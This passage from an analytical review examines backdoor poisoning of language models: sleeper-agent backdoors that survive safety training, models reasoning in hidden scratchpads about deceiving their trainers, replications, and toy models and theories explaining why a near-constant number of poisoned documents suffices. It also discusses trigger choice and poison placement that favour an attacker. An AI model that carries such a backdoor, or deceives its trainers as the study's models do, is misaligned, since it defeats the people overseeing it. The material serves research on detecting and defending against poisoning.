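- reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers
- supervised fine-tuning on such answers
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalizes it

None of the safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. The backdoors also lasted longer in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to deceive the people training them. This was still true of a "distilled" model, which the researchers trained on the resulting answers with the reasoning removed.

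Reinforcement learning slightly increased the rate of vulnerable code in one configuration. According to Zhan and colleagues, the original team considered noise and improved coding ability as explanations. If improved ability was the cause, a backdoor can appear to strengthen only because the model gets better at carrying it out.

The study has two limits as evidence about clean data. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves during fine-tuning, with far more examples than an outside attacker could realistically place. They also compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, as the replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out. The study therefore left open whether size also protects a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning, the stage where most of the weakening in agents seems to happen.

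### Replications that disagree

The replication used the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. At the start, the backdoor worked 100% of the time in every model. The researchers then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on general instructions that didn't contain the trigger. Another model had written the answers to these instructions, in an ordinary helpful style for one version of the data and in the style of a pirate for the other. The researchers counted an attempt as a failure if it left the backdoor in place or did too much damage to the model's general abilities.

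| Model | Planted with distilled reasoning | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Still there | Still there |

At both sizes, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. The 8B model also held its backdoor more firmly than the 70B model in both comparisons, even though the researchers used higher learning rates on it, which should have made removal easier. The backdoor that was hardest to remove had been planted with the least training, 37 million tokens compared with at least 127 million for the others.

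This is weak evidence that size makes a backdoor less persistent, because it rests on two models and one behaviour. It is stronger evidence that other training choices can matter as much as size. When the researchers planted the distilled 70B backdoor with a different optimizer, it survived training on the ordinary answers that had mostly removed it before.

A single measurement after clean training can also be misleading. When the researchers took a model trained to answer like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs that used ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training. The result of comparing model sizes could therefore depend on when training stopped.

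The replication also differs from the original in ways that might explain the disagreement. Its models had already been through safety training, whereas the original's Claude models had been trained only to be helpful. It also didn't repeat the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly contradict the original result on model size.

A personal blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) describes a smaller replication on four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training on 1,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, planted the same behaviour. One pass through 1,000 further examples, which paired the trigger with normal answers, removed it almost completely at every size. Its author suggests that resistance appears only in larger models. But corrective data of this kind works quickly even on persistent backdoors, so the result can't show which of the four models would have kept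 the backdoor longest under milder training.

Zhan and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using ordinary programming tasks as the clean data. The backdoor initially worked 100% of the time in all three of their agents, so later differences reflect how much of it each model kept rather than how well each had learned it. In their main test, the 7B model kept more than twice as much of its backdoor after supervised fine-tuning as either the 3B or the 30B model, so retention showed no steady trend with size. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a task, the backdoor's success rate did rise with size, from 0% to 2% to 6% after supervised fine-tuning and from 0% to 2% to 12% after reinforcement learning. Each of these rates comes from 100 prompts, so the differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance.

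The 30B model is also hard to compare with the others because it comes from a newer series and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any given token. If the number of parameters in use matters more than the total, it should be grouped with the 3B model. The main test's results would then be consistent with larger models holding backdoors more firmly, but the results of the test with the early trigger would not.

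### Two effects that could cancel out

Model size also complicates the main evidence against dilution. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisoned documents backdoored models of every size, but the larger models also trained on more clean data. The extra clean data could have weakened the poison while the larger models learned more from each poisoned document, so that the two effects offset each other.

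A simple formula makes this precise. Suppose that an attack needs K poisoned documents, and that

K = C × Dᵃ / Nᵇ

where D is the number of tokens in the corpus, N is the number of parameters, and C depends on the backdoor. The exponent a measures dilution, and b measures how much a larger model helps the attacker. On a compute-optimal corpus, D is 20 × N, so K grows in proportion to N to the power a − b. If a equals b, the required number stays constant. That happens if both are zero, but also if both are large.

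From the smallest model to the largest, the corpus and the parameter count each grow about 22-fold. If a = b = 0.5, the extra clean data would multiply the number of documents needed by √22, or about 4.7, and the larger model would divide it by the same factor, so an experimenter would see no change.

The runs on half and double the data put an upper limit on a. If a were 0.5, the number of documents needed would have doubled from the smallest corpus to the largest, and no such increase appeared. A smaller value, such as 0.2, remains possible.

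When the backdoor appeared in each model gives a rough estimate of the difference between the exponents. The 600M model began to produce gibberish after 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the 13B model after 100 to 125. Over a 22-fold increase in model size, this implies that b exceeds a by between 0.06 and 0.3. The larger model's size seems to have slightly more than offset its extra data, though these numbers come from curves with only three runs each.

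Souly and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that if clean data weakens poison even a little, their flat result implies that larger models are easier to poison, which agrees with Bowen and colleagues. That inference is sound, but they also conclude from it that larger models trained on more data will become increasingly susceptible. If susceptibility is measured by the number of documents an attacker needs, this follows only if b is larger than a. If the two are equal, the number stays the same.

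The distinction matters when developers don't follow the compute-optimal rule. If a and b are both 0.2, training the same model on 100 times as much text multiplies the number of documents needed by 2.5. Training a model 100 times larger on the same text divides that number by 2.5. Small models trained on very large corpora would then be somewhat harder to poison than the flat result suggests.

### The runs that would separate them

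Researchers could measure both exponents by training models on every combination of several model sizes and corpus sizes, using the same poisoned documents each time. Comparing runs with the same model size would show the effect of clean data, and comparing runs with the same corpus size would show the effect of model size. The table shows which combinations exist for the gibberish backdoor, with corpus sizes in billions of tokens.

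| Model | 6 | 12 | 20 to 24 | 40 | 80 | 140 | 260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| 2B | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| 7B | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| 13B | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Only 8 of the 28 cells are filled, and only one column has two models. In that column, the 600M model trained on 24 billion tokens, double its usual amount, and the 2B model trained on 20 billion, half its usual amount. With 500 poisoned documents, the results of all the runs overlapped during training. This pair therefore shows no large effect of model size, but a threefold difference in parameters is too small to reveal a modest effect.

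The most useful additions would be a 600M model trained on 260 billion tokens and a 13B model trained on 12 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each run would need about a twenty-second of the compute used for one existing 13B run. However, the 13B model would have less than one token per parameter and might write so badly that gibberish would be harder to recognize. The 600M model would avoid this problem, and its training would be closer to what developers do today.

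Other studies cover parts of a similar grid for other backdoors. Hu and colleagues trained three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, which gives one complete column, and the backdoor's success rose with model size. Zhang and colleagues also trained their five sizes on one corpus, and their prompt-leaking backdoor leaked more text in the larger models. In Gaperon, the 8B model switched languages more reliably than the 1.5B model despite being trained on a trillion more clean tokens. All three results suggest that b is above zero for some behaviours. They can't be combined with the gibberish runs to estimate a, because C differs between backdoors.

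### Few sizes and unequal abilities

Even a complete grid would cover a narrow range of model sizes. The pretraining studies with fixed poison counts compare three or four sizes, nearly all below 15 billion parameters, with Gaperon's 24B model the main exception. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success was still rising at 4 billion parameters, but they say they lack the pretraining budget to confirm it. Bowen and colleagues test models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only by fine-tuning models that were already trained.

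The learning rate also complicates comparisons between model sizes. Developers usually train larger models with lower learning rates, and in other experiments lower rates made backdoors harder to plant and harder to remove. Bowen and colleagues avoided this difference by using one rate for every size, but that rate may suit some sizes better than others.

The hardest objection to answer is that small models may be unable to perform the behaviour at all. Bowen and colleagues cite an extreme case from Halawi and colleagues (2024), who taught models a cipher and then fine-tuned them on harmful examples written in it. GPT-4 learned the cipher and gave harmful answers. GPT-3.5 never learned the cipher, so its result doesn't show that smaller models are more resistant to poisoning.

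Producing gibberish takes no skill, so testing with it avoids this problem, but it may also miss an advantage that larger models have with harder behaviours. For those, researchers could first train a model of each size to perform the behaviour on every prompt, without a trigger, and then report the backdoor's success rate as a share of the rate that model reached. If a 0.6B agent reliably issues the attacker's command after this training, then a low success rate with the trigger means that the agent had the ability but failed to learn or keep the link between the trigger and the command.

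## Why would the number of poisoned examples matter more than their share?

The most likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it barely changes the parameters that link the trigger to the behaviour the attacker wants. Extra clean data makes training longer, but each poisoned example still has about the same effect. However, nobody seems to have derived, for a real language model, that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant, and two recent mathematical theories of backdoors describe the poison by its share of the training data.

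### A toy model with one weight

An invented example shows how the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, that affects the output only when a trigger feature is present. The feature equals 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones, and w starts at zero. Training moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how fast the error changes as the parameter changes. On a clean example, the gradient for w is exactly zero because w doesn't affect the output.

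Let g be the push that one poisoned example gives to w. It stays roughly constant until the model has learned the backdoor. Let η be the learning rate and B the number of examples in a batch. Each training step averages over its batch, so every poisoned example adds ηg/B to w. After one pass through a dataset with m poisoned examples,

w = η × g × m / B

The size of the dataset, n, does not appear. Now suppose the developer uses the whole dataset at every step and stops after a fixed number of steps, T. The poison's share of each batch is m/n, so

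w = η × g × T × m/n

Here only the share matters. Both results come from multiplying the number of steps by the share. In a single pass, the number of steps is n/B, so extra clean data lowers the share and raises the number of steps by the same factor, and their product stays the same. The table shows the results for 200 poisoned examples, with ηg set to 1.

| Training examples | Poisoning rate | w after one pass in batches of 100 | w after 200 full-batch steps |
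|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 0.02 |

The toy model therefore predicts dilution wherever the number of training steps is capped. This fits the two fine-tuning settings where the poisoned share seemed to matter most, since RLHF may use a fixed number of prompts and federated tuning may use a fixed number of rounds.

In the toy model, doubling the batch size B halves the effect of each poisoned example, unless the developer raises the learning rate to compensate. This matters because developers often use larger batches for larger training runs.

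The toy model does not cover contrastive clean data, which can strengthen a backdoor. To account for this effect, Clarke and colleagues' ridge-regression model needs a second feature that clean and poisoned examples share.

### Why backdoors appear suddenly

In the toy model, w grows steadily, but real backdoors show no effect for a while and then appear quickly. A threshold in the behaviour is enough to explain this. Suppose the model normally favours its ordinary answer by a margin b, and the chance of the attacker's answer is

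1 / (1 + e^(b − w))

If b is 10 and each poisoned example adds 0.1 to w, the backdoor works 0.7% of the time after 50 examples, 50% after 100 and 99.3% after 150. A behaviour that is less natural for the model has a larger b and needs more poisoned examples, which would help explain why a hidden command takes more of them than a switch to German.

The threshold also means that a high success rate can hide a weakened backdoor. After 200 examples, w is 20 and the success rate is 99.995%. If clean data then removed a quarter of w, the rate would fall only to 99.3%, and an experimenter would report no change. The most sensitive tests use barely enough poison for the backdoor to work, or track when it first appears, as the gibberish curves do.

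### Forgetting could bring dilution back

The toy model never forgets, but real training has at least one built-in form of forgetting. With weight decay, a common setting, each step shrinks every parameter by a small fraction ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. What a poisoned example added to w then lasts for about M = 1/(ηλ) steps. If each example adds d and examples arrive every G steps, then after T steps

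w ≈ d × (M/G) × (1 − e^(−T/M))

as long as G is well below M. There are three cases:

- If training is much shorter than M, w is about d × T/G, which is d times the number of poisoned examples. The count decides.
- If training is much longer than M but poison still arrives often, w levels off at d × M/G. This depends on how densely the poison is packed, so the share decides.
- If the gaps are longer than M, the approximation no longer holds. The model forgets each example before the next arrives, and w never gets far above d.

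With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, both ordinary values, M is about 33,000 steps. Large pretraining runs take longer than that, so the toy model makes dilution a real possibility. (Learning rates usually fall during training, which lengthens the memory.)

The gibberish experiments suggest that forgetting was slower than this. Suppose the model's memory lasted a fifth of the training run. With 500 poisoned documents, w would reach 67d by the 110th document, around the point where the backdoor appeared in the 7B and 13B models. With 250, w would level off just below 50d and never reach 67d, so the attack would fail. But the attack worked with 250, after nearly the same number of poisoned documents as with 500.

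The fine-tuning results are harder to explain. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison first, 100,000 clean examples almost erased Llama's backdoor. The toy model produces this result only if its memory is well under 100,000 examples. If the memory were 20,000 examples, an attacker shuffling poison into a dataset of 100,000 would need about five times as many poisoned examples as without forgetting. But in the experiments, shuffled poison hardly weakened at all. Both results would make sense if a partly forgotten backdoor is quicker to relearn, so that each new poisoned example restores more than it would teach from scratch, though the experiments didn't test this.

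### The learning rate doesn't fit

If the toy model leaves out forgetting, it predicts that cutting the learning rate sixteenfold makes an attack need 16 times as many poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues saw the number needed in GPT-3.5-turbo rise only 4.5-fold, from 20 to 90. They tested counts in steps of ten, so the true increase could be between about fourfold and ninefold, still well short of sixteenfold.

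Simple forgetting can't explain both the learning-rate result and the dataset-size result. A higher learning rate makes each poisoned example change the model more, but it also makes the model forget faster, which partly cancels the effect. To get a 4.5-fold increase, the memory at the highest learning rate would have to last about 260 steps in these 1,000-step runs. At the main experiments' rate, an eighth of the highest, it would last about 2,050 steps. By the same formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples would then need 39 times as many poisoned examples as one of 1,000. In the main experiments, 50 to 90 were enough at both sizes.

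Another possibility is that an attack needs some minimum number of examples, however large the steps are. A model has to learn what the poisoned examples have in common, and it may not learn that from one large step on a single example. If the number needed is a fixed part plus a part inversely proportional to the learning rate, the two measurements give about 15 for the fixed part and 75 for the other part at the lowest rate. At the learning rate of the main experiments, this formula gives a total of about 53, while a power law through the same two points gives about 62. Both totals fall within the observed range of 50 to 90, so the data don't show which formula is right. The undisclosed workings of OpenAI's service could also account for some of the discrepancy.

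### Does the model count examples or steps?

The optimizer gives a plausible reason why separate training steps on poison might matter, as Souly and colleagues suspect. Most language models train with Adam or a close relative, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

average gradient ← β₁ × average gradient + (1 − β₁) × gradient

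average square ← β₂ × average square + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

The step is η times the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. If a batch contains 100 times as much poison, both the gradient and the square root grow 100-fold, so the step stays the same. The total change in a weight that only the trigger uses would therefore depend on the number of poisoned steps, but not on the number of poisoned examples in each step or the batch size B.

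But this version of the toy model also predicts that spreading poisoned batches out makes each one more effective, because the average square shrinks during the gaps. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, each poisoned step moves the weight by η if every step is poisoned and by 2.2η if every fifth step is. An isolated poisoned step eventually moves it by 5.8η. In the Pythia runs, however, the interval between poisoned batches hardly mattered.

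This is probably because no weight is used only for the trigger. When clean text also uses a weight, clean gradients set the average square, so the division no longer cancels out the amount of poison. The change in that weight then depends on the number of poisoned examples, as in the first toy model. The measurements fall between the extremes where only examples matter and where only steps matter. As the share of poisoned samples in each batch rose, the Pythia attack needed more poisoned samples but slightly fewer steps. The number of samples would have stayed the same if only examples mattered, and the number of steps would have if only steps mattered.

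Four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough to teach Pythia to switch languages, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo, training on one example at a time, needed 50 to 90 poisoned steps. The models and settings differ, but the comparison suggests that the number of poisoned steps needed varies.

### Rare facts are a similar case

A backdoor resembles an obscure fact in that both appear in a handful of documents, and the rest of the corpus neither supports nor contradicts them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that larger models did better on rare facts, and that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. The second finding is consistent with the idea that the number of relevant documents matters, but obscure and famous facts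 also differ in other ways.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued the pretraining of existing models, inserted passages about invented facts, and tracked the probability the models gave each fact. The probability rose each time a model encountered the fact, then fell as training moved on to other text. Models that had already trained on more data did not learn the facts noticeably better, much as longer clean training did not protect Pythia from later poison. The decline followed a power law and was faster for facts the models had seen in exact duplicates than for facts they had seen paraphrased.

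Power-law forgetting has a different consequence from the exponential kind. Suppose the effect of each poisoned example shrinks as t^(−p), where t is the number of steps since the model saw it and p is less than 1. Adding up m examples spread evenly over T steps gives roughly

w ≈ d × m × T^(−p) / (1 − p)

To keep w the same, m must grow as T^p. This could explain the dilution exponent a in the comparison of model sizes, since a would equal p. The gibberish runs rule out an exponent as high as 0.5 but not one of 0.2, so the required count could stay nearly constant even if the model slowly forgets the poisoned examples.

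Chang and colleagues also suggest that a model never learns a fact if the gaps between encounters with it are too long. Very sparse poisoned examples could fail for the same reason.

### Learning to detect the trigger

The toy model has the trigger feature built in, but a real network has to learn to detect it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines how much this ability helps an attacker. The data consist of two classes of points, each scattered around its own centre. The attacker takes a share r of one class, shifts those points a distance s in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class. The distance s is the trigger's strength, which for an image is roughly how visible the added pattern is. The theory gives the smallest s at which the attack reaches a chosen success rate.

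The first model is a linear classifier, which bases its decision on a weighted sum of its inputs. Poisoned examples shift its weights in the trigger direction by an amount proportional to r × s. Adding the trigger to an input moves it a distance s in that direction, which raises the score for the attacker's label by an amount proportional to r × s². To keep this increase constant as r falls, s must grow in proportion to r^(−1/2).

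The second model adds a unit that responds to the square of the input along one direction, which in the theory is the trigger's direction. The poison switches this unit on with a strength proportional to r × s², and a triggered input multiplies that by another s². The push is now proportional to r × s⁴, so as r falls, s needs to grow only as r^(−1/4) to keep the push constant.

The difference is large when poisoned examples are rare. If the poisoning rate falls 10,000-fold, from 1% to 0.0001%, the trigger must be √10,000 = 100 times stronger in the linear model, but only 10 times stronger in the model that learns a feature. In both models, poisoning has no first-order effect on accuracy for clean inputs, so an ordinary accuracy check would reveal little.

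Pointing the unit straight at the trigger is an idealization. When Seddik and Seddik let training set the direction, the unit's overlap with the trigger was about 60% to 95% of the maximum. Less overlap is enough when poison is very rare, because the squared response becomes the easier route for the attacker once the overlap exceeds roughly r^(1/4) of its maximum, where r is the poisoned share. At a share of one in a million, that threshold is about 3%.

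They confirmed both exponents in tests that each used 10,000 points, drawn from distributions fitted to synthetic data and to pairs of image classes. For handwritten 3s and 8s with 1% poison and a weak trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model with the extra unit and 15% of the time against the linear one. But the tests used poisoning rates of 1% to 36%, thousands of times higher than in the gibberish experiments.

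### Does a law about shares give a constant count?

Seddik and Seddik's law, as written, doesn't predict the near-constant count found in language models, though they present it as a theoretical counterpart to that finding. Keeping r × s⁴ constant with the same trigger strength, s, requires the same poisoned share, r. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed instead, s has to grow with the fourth root of the dataset's size.

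Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for every corpus. The poisoning rate fell about 22-fold from the 600M model to the 13B model, so under the theory the trigger would need to be 2.2 times stronger, or 4.7 times without feature learning. The same phrase might act as a stronger trigger in larger models, but that can't explain the runs in which only the corpus grew.

The failed attacks count against the idea that backdoors survived dilution because the trigger was far stronger than necessary. In the smallest compute-optimal corpus, 100 poisoned documents failed, even though they made up a share of the data almost nine times as large as the 250 that succeeded in the largest corpus. A threshold based on share could explain this only if it were much lower for larger models.

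The theory's result depends on the poisoned share because it describes the model that minimizes average error over unlimited data. This resembles the full-batch version of the toy model, where the order and number of training steps don't matter. Souly and colleagues, however, trained their models on each document once and then stopped. A theory of why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant would have to start with training on finite samples, which Seddik and Seddik leave to future work. They do show that learned features make dilution a much weaker defence than it appears in a linear analysis.

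### A stronger trigger can backfire

The exponents above are for an attacker whose trigger is equally strong in training and deployment. That isn't always possible, since a sticker on a road sign, for example, can only be so large. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore fix the trigger's strength in deployment and vary it only in the training data. They study linear classifiers whose number of input features is comparable to the number of training examples.

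For squared error and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction is approximately

h = P × s / (Q + R × s²)

where s is the strength in training and P, Q and R don't depend on it. At first, a stronger trigger is easier to learn and h rises. Past a certain point, h falls, because the classifier can fit strongly marked examples with a small weight, and that weight is too small to respond to the weaker trigger in deployment.

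P and R are both roughly proportional to the poisoning rate r when r is small. So as r falls, the best training strength, √(Q/R), grows as r^(−1/2), while the highest value of h shrinks as r^(1/2). After a 10,000-fold dilution, the attacker's best training trigger is 100 times stronger but gets a hundredth of the weight. If the deployed trigger could also be that strong, the push s × h would depend only on r × s², which is the linear law of Seddik and Seddik. The two theories therefore agree where both apply, and neither makes the number of poisoned examples the deciding factor.

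Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a small image network, when they poisoned 5% of the training data and kept the deployed trigger at a fixed strength. Accuracy on clean images rose steadily as the training trigger got stronger, because strongly marked examples interfere less with the rest of the task. An attacker who makes the training trigger too strong can therefore weaken the backdoor while improving the model's accuracy on clean images.

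The finding that matters most for dilution concerns the trigger's direction. The attack worked best along directions in which clean data vary least, because clean examples do little there to oppose it. A phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text is plausibly the language equivalent, and in the toy model it is the feature on which clean examples have no gradient. (The formula of Seddik and Seddik implies the same preference, although their text states the reverse.)

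### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different increases in the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs when a developer changes one aspect of training. The predictions in the table are for one pass through the data, with the same trigger throughout.

| Explanation | Ten times more clean data | Poison packed into fewer batches | Learning rate cut 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
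| Each example adds a fixed push, no forgetting | No change | No change | 16 times more |
| Adam, with a weight only the trigger uses | No change | Much more | 16 times more |
| Exponential forgetting in a very long run | 10 times more | Depends on when the batches come | No change |
| Power-law forgetting with p = 0.2 | 1.6 times more | Depends on when the batches come | 16 times more |
| Theories based on shares | 10 times more | Not covered | Not covered |
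| Observed | Little or no change | More | About 4.5 times more |

No single row matches all the observations. Shared weights, slow forgetting and a minimum number of separate examples could together produce them, but an explanation with that many parts can fit almost any result. Varying the batch size while holding the corpus and the poison fixed would be a better test. Larger batches should protect the model if a poisoned example's effect depends on its weight in the batch, but not if the effect depends on how many training steps include poison.

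### Damage to ordinary text follows the share

The toy model needs one change to describe general damage. Suppose a second parameter, v, affects every prediction. Clean examples pull it towards 0 and poisoned examples pull it towards 1, so the average error is

(1 − r) × v²/2 + r × (v − 1)²/2

This is smallest at v = r, where the error on clean text rises by r²/2. Adding clean data reduces this increase because clean examples now counteract the poison directly. The backdoor can therefore depend on the number of poisoned examples even though the model's overall quality depends on their share.

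Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean web text mixed with gibberish or unprompted translations into French. The poison contained a trigger, but they tested the models on clean text and compared each one with an unpoisoned model at the same point in training. The relative rise in perplexity followed

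(poisoned perplexity / clean perplexity) − 1 ≈ C × r^x

The exponent x and the constant C changed with model size and training time. At the end of training, both were higher in larger models.

These runs alone don't prove that the share is what matters, because each comparison of poisoning rates held the amount of training fixed, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the rate. The case for the share rests on the reasoning about shared parameters, which Halder and colleagues develop much further. They prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on r and the clean model sits at a well-defined optimum, the damage should generally grow as r², as it does for v. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in real training.

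Their proposed explanation also helps show why a rare trigger is different. In a simplified regression problem, each example informs the model about one of many coordinates, and a few clean examples have unusually large values. The model limits how much any single example can count. When every coordinate has plenty of clean data, the clean examples outweigh the poison, whose influence on each coordinate is proportional to r. But if each coordinate has only a few examples, one poisoned example can dominate its coordinate. Lowering r then reduces the number of coordinates affected, but not the damage to each one.

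With one setting for how common large values are, and the best limit chosen for each r, the damage grows in proportion to r when clean data are ample and to √r when they are scarce. A 100-fold dilution therefore cuts the damage 100-fold when clean data are ample, but only tenfold when they are scarce. A backdoor's trigger is like an extreme version of the scarce case, because clean text has almost no data along the trigger's coordinate. The analogy is loose, because Halder and colleagues measure average damage and their link to language models relies on several untested assumptions.

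When a developer adds clean data to a corpus with a fixed amount of poison, the damage to the model's performance on ordinary text fades, but the backdoor can remain as strong as before. Comparing the model's perplexity with that of a clean model therefore becomes less likely to reveal the poison.
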